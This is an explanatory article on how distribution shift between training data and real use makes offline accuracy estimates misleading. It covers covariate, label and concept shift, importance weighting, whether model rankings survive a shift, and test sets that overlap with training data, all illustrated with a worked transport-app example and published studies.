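# How distribution shift between training data and real use makes offline performance estimates misleading

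## What an offline estimate measures

Developers usually test a machine-learning model before anyone relies on it. They run it on stored historical cases with known answers and compute a figure such as the percentage it got right. That figure is an offline estimate. Deployed performance, which engineers also call run-time or online performance, is how well the model does on the cases it meets in real use. The two can differ greatly when the stored cases came from conditions unlike those of real use. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift, and it occurs in traffic forecasting, automated driving, and systems that recommend films and products.

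Suppose a city's transport app predicts where each user is heading so that it can show the right departures when it opens. The team holds out a random 10,000 of last year's trips, trains a model on the rest, and finds that it predicts the correct destination for 91.5% of the held-out trips. The app goes live in June, and over the summer the model is right 78% of the time. The team calculated the 91.5% correctly, and the 10,000 trips were a fair sample of last year's. But last year's users were mostly commuters, while many of the summer users are visitors, and a large employer has moved its offices across the river.

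### Training, validation and test data

A team like this one normally divides its historical data into three parts. The learning algorithm fits the model to the training set. The team uses the validation set for decisions the algorithm does not make itself, such as how large the model should be or which of several candidates to keep. It does not use the test set until it has made those decisions. Researchers on recommendation systems work in much the same way. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes how they split a log of past ratings or listening histories, let the model infer preferences from one portion, and score it on another. This is easy enough to repeat on several datasets. Live trials are more realistic, but most academics have no platform on which to run them. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey,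 describes offline evaluation as the field's dominant method.

To see what the test score estimates, write x for an input (the time, the place, the user's recent trips), y for the correct answer and f for the model. A loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is; for plain accuracy it is 0 when the model is right and 1 when it is wrong. On n test cases the average loss is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

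Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat this number as a measurement of something that nobody can observe directly, the expected error

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

An offline estimate measures a model's average loss over an unlimited supply of cases from the distribution behind the test data. A distribution here means the probabilities of all the combinations of input and answer. The measurement is sound if the test data are independent of the model, the cases are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them.

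If these conditions hold, the team has a good estimate of how its model does on trips like last year's, but none of them concerns deployment. The historical data come from the source distribution, pₛ(x, y), and the cases in real use come from the target distribution, pₜ(x, y). The offline evaluation estimates average loss under pₛ. Using it to estimate deployed performance requires the further assumption that pₜ = pₛ, or at least that any difference between them does not change the average loss.

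People seldom state this assumption, because it is built into the standard methods. Amos Storkey complained in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) that textbook methods rely on the two domains matching, or on the mismatch making no difference. For some systems, the target distribution does not exist before launch. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), a paper on interactive language models, treats the mix of prompts that users send as dependent on the model they are talking to, so comparing two models on one common set of prompts is not enough to predict the outcome of a live experiment.

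### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between pₛ(x, y) and pₜ(x, y). To say more about a particular shift, one can factor the joint probability in either of two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y).

The joint distribution of inputs x and answers y can be written as p(x)p(y|x), where p(x) is how common each input is and p(y|x) is the probability of each answer given the input. It can also be written as p(y)p(x|y), where p(y) is how common each answer is and p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs that have that answer. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) sorts shifts by which of these factors changes and which stays the same.

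**Covariate shift** means that pₛ(x) ≠ pₜ(x) while pₛ(y|x) = pₜ(y|x). Statisticians call an input variable a covariate. The transport app's visitors are an example if the model can identify them by their lack of a trip history. A person with no history who opens the app at the central station on a Saturday goes to the same places as such people did last year, but last year's data included few of them. The same thing happens on a film service when an advertising campaign brings in thousands of accounts with two or three ratings each. People with a given short history want the same films as such people did before, but there are now many more of them.

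Storkey argues that covariate shift gives no reason to change a model that already has p(y|x) right. In his example, a smoking ban changes how much people smoke but not the cancer risk at a given level of smoking. However, some inputs are harder to predict than others, so even a model with the right probabilities for every input will score worse on average if the hard inputs become more common.

**Label shift** means that pₛ(y) ≠ pₜ(y) while pₛ(x|y) = pₜ(x|y). It fits problems in which the label causes the input. For example, a phone might infer from its motion sensor whether its owner is on a bus or in a car. The vehicle causes the vibration, and a bus strike changes how many people ride buses but not how a bus shakes. In recommendation, a shop might guess from a browsing session whether the visitor is buying a gift. Gift-buying is far more common in December than in October, but gift-buyers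 browse in much the same way.

Suppose a certain rattle occurs on 30% of bus trips and 10% of car trips. When the two kinds of trip are equally common, a rattling phone has a 75% chance of being on a bus. If the strike cuts buses to one trip in five, that chance falls to 43%, and "car" becomes the better guess for the same sensor reading, though a model that learned before the strike would still guess "bus".

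**Concept shift** means that the same input now has a different correct answer, or different odds of each answer. After the employer's move, a trip that starts from the same flat at eight on a Tuesday ends on the other bank. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a recommendation system that works all winter but keeps recommending Santa hats long after Christmas. Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider concept shift the hardest of the three to deal with. In an extreme case, every answer flips while the inputs stay the same, so someone who sees only the inputs cannot detect the change.

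These categories can overlap. The strike changed the odds attached to a rattle, so it is also concept shift if the term is read loosely. Moreno-Torres and colleagues avoid this overlap by making the definition depend on the direction of cause. Where inputs cause answers, concept shift is a change in p(y|x) with p(x) fixed. Where answers cause inputs, as in the phone example, it is a change in p(x|y) with p(y) fixed. The strike did not cause such a change, so it is not concept shift under their definition. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows that a single change can satisfy the definitions of both covariate and label shift, and separates the two by requiring that p(x|y) also change under covariate shift.

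The type of shift depends on both what changed in the world and which inputs the team chose to record. If the shop's model receives the date as an input, then a January customer and a December customer are different inputs, and the Santa hat example becomes a case of covariate shift in which the training data contain no examples from January.

Real deployments often combine several changes, as the transport app does. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) explains that the covariate and label shift assumptions are popular because they are intuitive and easy to compute with, and notes the criticism that neither is sufficient alone for common tasks. It analyses a broader class of shifts, which arise when covariate shift follows label shift or the reverse. Each assumption permits a different correction to the offline estimate, and correcting for the wrong kind of shift can mislead as badly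 as making no correction.

Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), for cases such as sample surveys, where the people observed differ from the whole population. He showed that when a model's form is too simple for the true relation, the best fit in large samples comes from weighting each observation by how much more common its input is in the population than in the data. When the form is correct, ordinary unweighted fitting is best. A 2006 workshop led to a volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues credit with the first use of "dataset shift" as a general name. Older papers call label shift "prior probability shift" and concept shift "concept drift". Moreno-Torres and colleagues also found one definition of covariate shift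 under which p(y|x) changes, although the term usually means that p(y|x) stays the same.

### Other reasons for a disappointing launch

A model can also perform poorly when nothing has shifted, most familiarly because of overfitting. A sufficiently flexible model can memorise its training examples, answer all of them correctly and still be useless on new ones. Developers test models on held-out data to detect this. If the transport model had scored 99% on its training trips and 78% on the test trips, overfitting would be the natural diagnosis. But it scored 91.5% on trips it had never seen, so the fall to 78% needs another explanation.

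A subtler form of overfitting is to the test set itself, so testing on that set does not reveal it. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* describes how this happens when a developer looks at the test score, has a new idea, and tests again on the same data. If each of 20 candidate models independently has a 5% chance of a misleading score, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a misleading score, and the developer may well pick that one. Developers make the problem worse when they also use the test scores to decide what to build next.

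The metric may also differ from the real goal. Suppose the transport model does reach 91.5% accuracy in use, mostly by predicting that people go home in the evening. The offline estimate was correct, but that accuracy is of little use to people who already know the way home and open the app for unfamiliar trips, on which the model fails. Freiesleben and Zezulka make the same point about WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasts. Its scores justify a policymaker's choice of model only if they reflect the consequences of the decisions that follow. According to *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, offline work on recommendation similarly assumes that past interactions are a meaningful proxy for what users prefer, and that skill at predicting withheld interactions goes along with good recommendations. These assumptions can fail even if the source and target distributions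 are identical.

### Why a larger test set does not help

The remaining concern is chance, since a small test set may happen to contain easy cases. Each test case is either right or wrong, so if the true accuracy is a, the standard error of the accuracy measured on n cases is √(a(1−a)/n). For 91.5% on 10,000 cases, that is 0.28 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, is about ±0.55 points. The team could fairly report an accuracy between 90.9% and 92.1%. With only 200 test trips, the interval would have been ±3.9 points, and with a million, about ±0.05.

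This interval covers only sampling error. The University of Edinburgh's *Error bars* teaches students to ask, before they take such an interval seriously, whether future inputs will come from the same distribution, whether the relation between inputs and outputs will stay the same, and whether the test cases are independent. If the 10,000 trips came from 300 people with fixed habits, they carry less information than 10,000 trips by different people, and ±0.55 is too narrow even for last year's conditions.

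*Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) divides the total error of an estimate into a sampling part, caused by having finite data, and a distributional part, caused by drawing the data from the wrong distribution. More data of the same kind reduce only the sampling part. *Calibrated inference* (2022) shows that widening the interval by a fixed safety factor can't account for the distributional part, because the factor needed grows without limit as the sample grows. The transport app's deployed accuracy, for example, is 13.5 points below the offline estimate. To reach that far, the interval from 10,000 trips would have to be about 25 times as wide, and the interval from a million trips about 250 times as wide, because a bigger test set narrows the interval without correcting the estimate.

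In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found that accuracy can fall substantially even when the shift is about as mild as one could arrange. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that was for years a standard test of image recognition. The team built a new test set of 10,000 images from the same photo-sharing site, using pictures from a similar period and the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points across a wide range of models, compared with a sampling error of at most about one point either way. The best model went from 83% to 72%.

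Recht and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a difference in distribution, which they trace to the step where human workers decided which candidate pictures were good enough to keep. The other possible cause was overfitting, since researchers had tuned their models on the old test set for almost a decade. If that were the main cause, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because they had the most tuning behind them. They lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues could not separate the two explanations for any single model, so their argument rests on the pattern across all of them. A test set they built from only the easiest images in their candidate pool also supports their explanation, because the models scored almost exactly their original accuracies on it.

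## How a shift turns into an error in the estimate

The transport app lost accuracy over the summer for two reasons: more of its users were visitors, and a large employer had moved. A little algebra separates the two effects. Write rₛ(x) for the model's average loss on input x under the source distribution, and rₜ(x) for its average loss on the same input under the target distribution. Averaging over all inputs gives the expected loss, or risk, in each case: Rₛ = Σ pₛ(x) rₛ(x) and Rₜ = Σ pₜ(x) rₜ(x), with integrals in place of sums if the inputs are continuous. Adding and subtracting Σ pₜ(x) rₛ(x) then gives

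Rₜ − Rₛ = Σ [pₜ(x) − pₛ(x)] rₛ(x) + Σ pₜ(x) [rₜ(x) − rₛ(x)].

Apart from sampling error, the left-hand side is the error in the offline estimate. The first sum on the right, the composition term, keeps the model's loss on each input at its historical level and changes only how common the inputs are. The second sum, the concept term, keeps the mix of inputs as it is in real use and changes only the answers. Under pure covariate shift, the concept term is zero.

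### Two groups of users

In a simplified version of the app, every user is either a regular or a newcomer, and nothing else affects how hard a trip is to predict. Model A is right on 95% of trips by regulars and 60% of trips by newcomers. Regulars make 90% of the trips in the test set, so the offline estimate is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. In deployment, newcomers make half the trips, so accuracy falls to 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5%, even though the model is as accurate on each group as before. If the employer's move also cuts accuracy on regulars to 85%, deployed accuracy is 72.5%. Of the 19 points lost, 14 come from the change in composition and 5 from concept shift.

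A change in the mix can also leave accuracy unchanged or raise it. Let w(x) = pₜ(x)/pₛ(x) be the importance weight, or how many times as common an input is in the target as in the source. The composition term equals the covariance between w(x) and rₛ(x) under the source distribution. Accuracy therefore falls only if the inputs that become more common tend to be ones the model gets wrong. For example, if all the newcomers left, accuracy would rise to 95%.

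The distance between two distributions doesn't show whether a shift will raise or lower accuracy. The total variation distance between a 90/10 mix and a 50/50 mix is 0.4, which means only that accuracy will change by at most 40 points in either direction. For this reason, *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful shift in models for tabular data, expresses the accuracy gap in terms of the density ratio. Its experiments include benign shifts in income and hospital-readmission data, where the distributions differ but a detector of lost accuracy should not raise an alarm.

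### How the better model can lose offline

Suppose the team has two other candidates. Model B is a little worse than Model A on regulars but much better on newcomers. Model C is mediocre on everyone.

| Model | Regulars | Newcomers | Offline estimate (90/10) | Deployed accuracy (50/50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 77.5% |
| B | 90% | 80% | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

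A team that chooses by the offline estimate picks Model A, which is 7.5 points less accurate in deployment than Model B. If q is the newcomers' share of trips, Model A's accuracy is 95 − 35q and Model B's is 90 − 10q, so Model B is more accurate once newcomers make more than 20% of trips. The order can reverse because each model is more accurate on one of the groups. Model A is also more accurate than Model C on regulars but less accurate on newcomers, so their order would reverse if newcomers made more than about 71% of trips. If one model is more accurate than another on every group, no change in the mix of groups can make it less accurate overall.

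Model C's performance does not drop between test and deployment, but it is the worst of the three models in both, so a small drop is a poor reason to prefer a model. *ControlledShifts* (2026) found this pattern in trajectory prediction, which in automated driving means forecasting where nearby road users will move. It ranked models by prediction quality under shift and by stability, which compares each model's performance under shift with its performance before. One ranking was nearly the reverse of the other. A naive reference model degraded less than every learned model, although the learned models were generally much stronger in absolute terms. AutoBot, a learned model, had the best collision rate of all under shift despite a larger relative drop.

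### Correcting the mix with importance weights

If the team knows what the mix will be in deployment, it can correct the offline estimate without collecting new answers. It multiplies the loss on each test case by that case's importance weight:

R̂_w(f) = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The expected value of the weighted estimate is Σ pₛ(x) w(x) rₛ(x) = Σ pₜ(x) rₛ(x), so weighting removes the composition term and leaves the concept term unchanged. For this to equal the target risk, there must be no concept shift, and every input that occurs in the target must have some chance of occurring in the source.

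In the example, a regular's trip gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a newcomer's trip gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. In a test set of 10,000 trips, the 9,000 regular trips then count as 5,000, and the 1,000 newcomer trips also count as 5,000. The weighted estimates are 77.5% for Model A and 85.0% for Model B, so the team now correctly picks Model B.

The correction costs precision, because much of the estimate now rests on a minority of the cases. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative:

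n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Here the effective sample size is 10,000² / 27,778 = 3,600. The 95% interval around Model A's accuracy widens from ±0.55 points to about ±1.4. Calculating the interval group by group gives ±1.5, because the trips with large weights also have the most variable outcomes. If newcomers had made only 1% of the test trips, each of their trips would have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be below 400.

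In practice, the team has to estimate the weights. A common method is to pool equal numbers of inputs from the source and the target and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives an input a probability π(x) of coming from the target, the weight is π(x)/(1 − π(x)). A newcomer's trip has π = 5/6, so its weight is 5. The method needs no correct answers from the target, but for inputs that are rare in the source, a small error in π can change the weight a lot. A π of 0.98 gives a weight of 49, while a π of 0.99 gives 99. Evaluators of recommendation systems use the same idea, with weights based on the logging policy's probabilities of showing each item to users.

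Weighting fails altogether if a group is absent from the test set. With no newcomers among the 10,000 trips, their weight would be 0.5/0, and software that rescales the remaining weights to average 1 would report 95%. But the test set has no information about newcomers. The model could be right on anywhere from none to all of their trips, so deployed accuracy could be between 47.5% and 97.5%. The team needs labelled trips by newcomers, or an assumption about how they resemble regulars.

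### What weighting leaves uncorrected

After the employer's move, Model A's true accuracy is 72.5%, but the weighted estimate stays at 77.5%. If the move were the only change, the error would be 9 points instead of 5. The mix would be the same as before, so every weight would be 1, and the estimate would stay at 91.5% while accuracy fell to 82.5%.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) shows that the two kinds of shift respond differently to correction. It studies systems that answer only when they are confident enough, using data that include requests to a virtual assistant. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic, the precision of the system's existing policy fell to 0.753. Reweighting with the exact new frequencies restored it to 0.935, though the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed but the inputs did not, reweighting by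 input frequencies could not correct for the shift. After a 5% shift of this kind, recalibrating with fresh labels brought precision back to 0.913, but the system answered about half as many requests. After a 10% shift, the recalibrated system answered none.

For label shift, the weight becomes pₜ(y)/pₛ(y). People can easily blame a change in label frequencies for more of the error than it caused. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) tested fake-news classifiers on topics absent from their training data. For the selected model, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.99 to 0.81. Precision, the share of positive verdicts that are correct, fell from 0.993 to 0.701. Recall, the share of positive articles the model finds, fell only from 0.988 to 0.950. The share of positive articles had dropped from 46% to 12%, and the paper takes the fall in precision as a sign that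 the decision threshold no longer suited the class frequencies.

The published figures suggest that the change in class frequencies caused the smaller part of the drop in precision. They imply that the model wrongly flagged about 0.6% of negative articles in the original test and about 5.5% on the new topics. Under pure label shift, that rate would have stayed the same and precision would have fallen only to about 0.96. Most of the drop came from the model wrongly flagging more of the negative articles on new topics. A new threshold might recover some of the lost precision, but weighting the old test cases by class frequency would not have predicted the loss.

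### Which term dominates in practice

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to measure the two terms on real data. Their starting point is that nobody can compare answers for inputs that occur on only one side. If Maryland has kinds of worker that West Virginia lacks, the West Virginia data cannot show whether such workers' chances of a job differ between the states. They therefore measure concept shift on a shared distribution that favours inputs common to both sides:

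s(x) ∝ pₛ(x) pₜ(x) / (pₛ(x) + pₜ(x)).

The total change in loss then has three parts. The first comes from moving from the source mix to the shared mix with the old answers, the second from changing the answers on the shared mix, and the third from moving from the shared mix to the target mix with the new answers. The first and third parts are both composition. A large third part suggests that the target data includes cases that the source data rarely or never contained. The weights again come from a classifier that separates source inputs from target inputs. The method also needs some labelled target cases, so it can explain a drop already measured but cannot forecast one.

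The choice of mix affects the answer. In the two-group example, the shared distribution is 79% regulars, and Model A's 19-point loss divides as follows.

| Mix on which the concept change is measured | Concept shift | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment (50% regulars) | 5.0 points | 14.0 points |
| Shared (79% regulars) | 7.9 points | 11.1 points |
| Test set (90% regulars) | 9.0 points | 10.0 points |

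The employer's move lowers performance on regulars by ten points in every row, but its contribution to the overall drop depends on how many regulars there are. A claim that composition caused most of a drop is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the mix, although composition does account for most of the drop in all three rows here.

Cai and colleagues tested their method on shifts with known causes. They trained a model on census data to predict employment in West Virginia, without education as an input. The model was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The method attributed a substantial part of the drop to concept shift. When they added education and trained a new model on the West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland was 70%. In another experiment, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, and Cai and colleagues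 traced the loss in accuracy to the composition of the data. Reweighting the training data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, they trained a new model on people of all ages, which raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the study behind the WhyShift benchmark, used tabular data from the US census, road accidents and taxi trips, mostly to test models moved from one place to another. Accuracy fell by more than eight points in 169 source–target pairs. The study attributes most of the loss to concept shift, rather than to changes in composition, in 80% of those pairs according to its introduction and 87.2% according to its detailed results. These percentages describe large drops in a handful of datasets, so they do not show how often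 concept shift dominates in general.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing inputs are the reason. A photograph usually contains what a person needs to label it, whereas a census record omits much of what determines someone's income. Their model for predicting whether people earn over $50,000 lost 10.3 points between California and Puerto Rico, and concept shift accounted for 89% of that. Adding a variable for English-language ability cut the drop to 2.1 points. Part of the apparent change in how the labour market rewards people was therefore a difference in English-language ability, which the original model did not have as an input.

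### When rankings survive

The reversal between Models A and B might suggest that offline comparisons are worthless under shift. Much of the evidence from image recognition points the other way. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set, a straight line described the relation between old and new accuracy well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

For a model that scored 80% on the old test, the predicted score on the new one was 68.6%. On a rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the line relating new scores to old ones was steeper, with a slope of 1.69. The best model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and an early neural network's fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. The offline estimates were wrong for every model, but they were still a good guide for choosing a model.

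In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested how far this regularity extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on source data against its accuracy on target data. Both accuracies were on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On satellite photographs from later years and a different mix of regions, a straight line explained 98% of the variation in target accuracy (R² = 0.984). On one rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, the R² was 0.997 across 1,060 models. Training a model for longer or on more source data moved it along the same line.

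Such a line can predict a new model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes the procedure for tabular data, which is to measure several models on both source and target, fit the line, and check its R² before using it. The procedure still requires labelled target cases for the models used to fit the line.

Miller and colleagues also offer a simplified theory. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions, and the shift changes their spread and separation and moves their centres in a random direction. That direction is almost at right angles to the one a given linear classifier relies on, so the move hardly affects any particular model. The change in spread and separation affects all models by the same factor on the probit scale. The theory requires the shift to be unrelated to the features the models use. An influx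 of newcomers breaks this condition for any model that depends on users' histories.

### Where the line bends, scatters or reverses

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to this pattern. On Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on the source hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on a new hospital. Adding simple random noise to CIFAR-10 images also broke the pattern, giving an R² of 0.44. When they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images, R² rose to 0.93, as their theory predicts.

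Liu and colleagues compared 22 algorithms on tabular data, with 200 settings for each, and fitted lines to the plain accuracies. They found that the lines fit poorly where concept shift is strong.

| Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
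| Health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

In the last row, Liu and colleagues created a shift by changing the age mix within California. Accuracy fell more than it did in the move to Puerto Rico, yet source accuracy remained a good guide to target accuracy. The size of a drop therefore does not show whether the ranking has held. The share of the drop due to concept shift does not show this by itself either, since the taxi data have the highest share but only a middling fit between source and target accuracy.

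Source accuracy is still somewhat informative when the fit is poor, but sometimes it is misleading. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten networks on Camelyon17 for one to ten passes through the data. Within most of the networks, accuracy at the new hospital fell as accuracy at the old ones rose. They found inverse patterns to some extent on four of five other datasets, one of them a collection of research papers spread over time. They attribute these patterns to features that help in the source but mislead in the target, such as an image background that goes with one class of object in the source and another class in the target.

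Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such cases because of the models they sampled. The inverse pattern disappeared from their own results when they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all the networks together. They got the clearest reversals with a method that forces models to rely on different features. Ordinary training produces fewer such models, so a team comparing standard candidates may seldom see a reversal. The team may also never consider the model that would have done best in deployment, especially if it uses source accuracy to decide when to stop training.

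Two other studies identify conditions that change the linear relation between source and target accuracy. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that accuracies on different subpopulations form a moon shape when plotted against each other if the data contain spurious correlations, which are associations that hold in the source but are unreliable elsewhere. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) added wrong labels to training images that also contained a spurious colour cue. Source and target accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. Stopping training before the model had fitted all the wrong labels kept the relation positive.

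Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the most direct challenge to the line in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They searched standard target datasets for subsets on which models with better source accuracy have worse target accuracy. For chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation between source and target accuracy across models was 0.86 on the full set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total. Models that were more accurate overall were less accurate on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining. In a wildlife dataset, the equivalent subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared photographs, while the excluded images looked more like the training data.

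The search was designed to find negative correlations, so finding some is unsurprising. The result is more convincing because Salaudeen and colleagues tested each subset on models that had played no part in the search, and because random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation. The subsets ranged from 75% or more of the X-rays to 6% of a set of sketches. The search needs the correct answers, however, so a team cannot use it to identify in advance which cases will cause trouble. As in the two-group example, a ranking that holds on average over one target mix can reverse if deployment concentrates on part of it.

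In a companion paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) examine why benchmarks show the line so often. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, prove that the line disappears under those conditions, and find that most leading benchmarks do not meet them. On this view, the many straight lines in the literature partly reflect which shifts researchers chose to collect.

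The choice of metric can also make a ranking of model versions fail under shift. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) tracked a model's perplexity during training. Perplexity is low when the model gives high probability to the right answers. On source data, it fell as a standard measure of correctness rose, with a correlation of −0.94. Under shift, the version with the best accuracy had some of the worst perplexity. The model had become more confident as it trained, so its remaining errors raised perplexity sharply even as it got more answers right.

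### What to expect when comparing models

A stable ranking requires fairly specific conditions. Teney and colleagues summarise Mania and Sra's explanation that the line appears when cases are about as likely in the target as in the source, and when a weaker model is seldom right where a stronger one is wrong. Models A and B fail the second condition badly, since Model B must be right on at least 20% of the newcomers' trips in the data where Model A is wrong.

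A ranking is most likely to hold when the shift is mild, the correct answers have not changed, and the candidate models learned from the same data and differ mainly in general ability. A rebuilt test set is the typical example. Pretraining on other data can make the ranking less reliable. In Miller and colleagues' wildlife experiment, the line relating accuracy before and after the shift was different for models pretrained on ImageNet than for models trained only on the wildlife photographs, so a single line would have mispredicted one group or the other.

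Models with similar source accuracy are more likely to differ in deployment when several features predict the answer equally well in the source but only some remain reliable, because source accuracy doesn't show which features a model uses. If a feature's relationship to the answer reverses, the models that use it most will score above the others offline and below them in deployment. Teney and colleagues note that in a very severe shift, no model transfers well and the differences between models hardly matter.

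Trip records and viewing histories probably behave more like the census tables than like photographs, because they record what people did but not most of their reasons. The transport team could reasonably trust an offline comparison between two versions of Model A, one of which was trained on twice as many trips. If the team expects many users without a history, it should be much warier of an offline comparison between a model that relies on each user's history and one that uses mainly the time and place.

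## Test sets that resemble the training data more than real use

The transport team drew its 10,000 test trips at random from last year's records. Most people in the test set therefore also appear in the training set, often with trips from the same week, and a model can score well on them by memorising where each person usually goes. A random split gives both sets the same mix of users, dates and habits, so the team could not have used the test to foresee problems with summer visitors or a relocated employer.

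Splitting the data differently would have given different scores. If the team had kept all of some people's trips out of the training data and tested on those people, Model A would probably have scored closer to its 60% on newcomers than to 91.5%. If the team had trained on January to October and tested on November and December, the score would have reflected whatever changed in the autumn. Each split tests the model on one kind of new data, and the team needs a split that tests it on the kind it will receive after launch.

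*MotiveMob* (2026), a study of a system that generates people's daily movements, randomly split 25 people's daily records from January to October 2019 into 3,559 for training and 908 for testing. It checked that no person's day appeared in both sets, but still labels the result "in-distribution", meaning that the evaluation does not test how well the system handles new users or later dates.

### Trajectory overlap in next-location prediction

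Luca, Pappalardo and colleagues (2022) measured how much the similarity between test and training data matters for models that predict where a person will go next. They used five public datasets: three of check-ins at places, recorded by apps (Gowalla, Foursquare in New York and Foursquare in Tokyo), and two of taxi GPS traces (Porto and San Francisco). They sorted each user's trajectories by date and used the first 70% for training, the next 10% for validation and the last 20% for testing. They scored the models by accuracy at five, the share of cases in which the true next place is among the model's top five guesses.

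This chronological split is less strict than it sounds. It divides each user's data separately, so everyone in the test set also has a history in the training set. Luca and colleagues also followed an earlier study in dropping users with fewer than ten records or five trajectories. Together, these choices exclude first-time visitors to the city from the test.

For each test trajectory, they searched the training set for the trajectory that overlapped with it most, measuring overlap in three ways. For example, a test trajectory from home to the station to the office overlaps with a training trajectory from home to the station to the gym to the office.

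- **Jaccard similarity** ignores order and divides the number of places the two trajectories share by the number of places in either. The result here is 3/4, or 75%.
- **Longest common sub-trajectory** takes the longest series of places that both trajectories visit in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the test trajectory. The result is 3/3, or 100%.
- **Overlap from the end** counts matching places backwards from the last one and stops at the first mismatch. The office matches but the station and the gym do not, so the result is 1/3, or 33%.

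The formula printed in the paper for the first measure, (|P ∪ R| − |P ∩ R|)/|P ∪ R|, is the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and would give 25% in the example. The intended measure is almost certainly the Jaccard similarity, because 1 means full overlap in the text and accuracy rises with the reported overlap.

The next table shows the results on Foursquare New York for DeepMove, a neural network that combines a person's current trajectory with their earlier ones. Its overall accuracy at five was 25.9%. The accuracies in the second column are from the paper, but the two mixes are invented. The first mix is one of many that would reproduce the overall score.

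| Jaccard overlap with training data | DeepMove's accuracy | Mix giving the test score | Mix with more new routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 5.1% | 36% | 60% |
| 20–40% | 24.1% | 42% | 28% |
| 40–60% | 53.9% | 13% | 8% |
| 60–80% | 71.6% | 6% | 3% |
| 80–100% | 87.3% | 3% | 1% |
| **Overall accuracy** | | **25.9%** | **17.1%** |

The overall score is the average accuracy across the five bins, weighted by the number of test cases in each. It therefore falls when new routes become more common, just as Model A's accuracy fell with more newcomers. New visitors would lower the score for the same reason if their routes were unlike those in the training data, but the usual route from the airport to the centre may overlap heavily with other people's trips.

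Part of the steep rise in accuracy comes from how the measures are defined. They use the whole test trajectory, including the places the model has to predict, so a trip with low overlap is often one whose destination is missing from the closest training trips. For the same reason, a team can't assign a trip to a bin until the trip is over, so the bins are useful for analysing a score afterwards but not for deciding which live predictions to distrust.

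The rise is also less steep on some datasets. In the Porto taxi data, where each "user" is a vehicle that carries many different passengers, DeepMove's accuracy rose from 9.8% in the lowest Jaccard bin to 65.1% in the highest.

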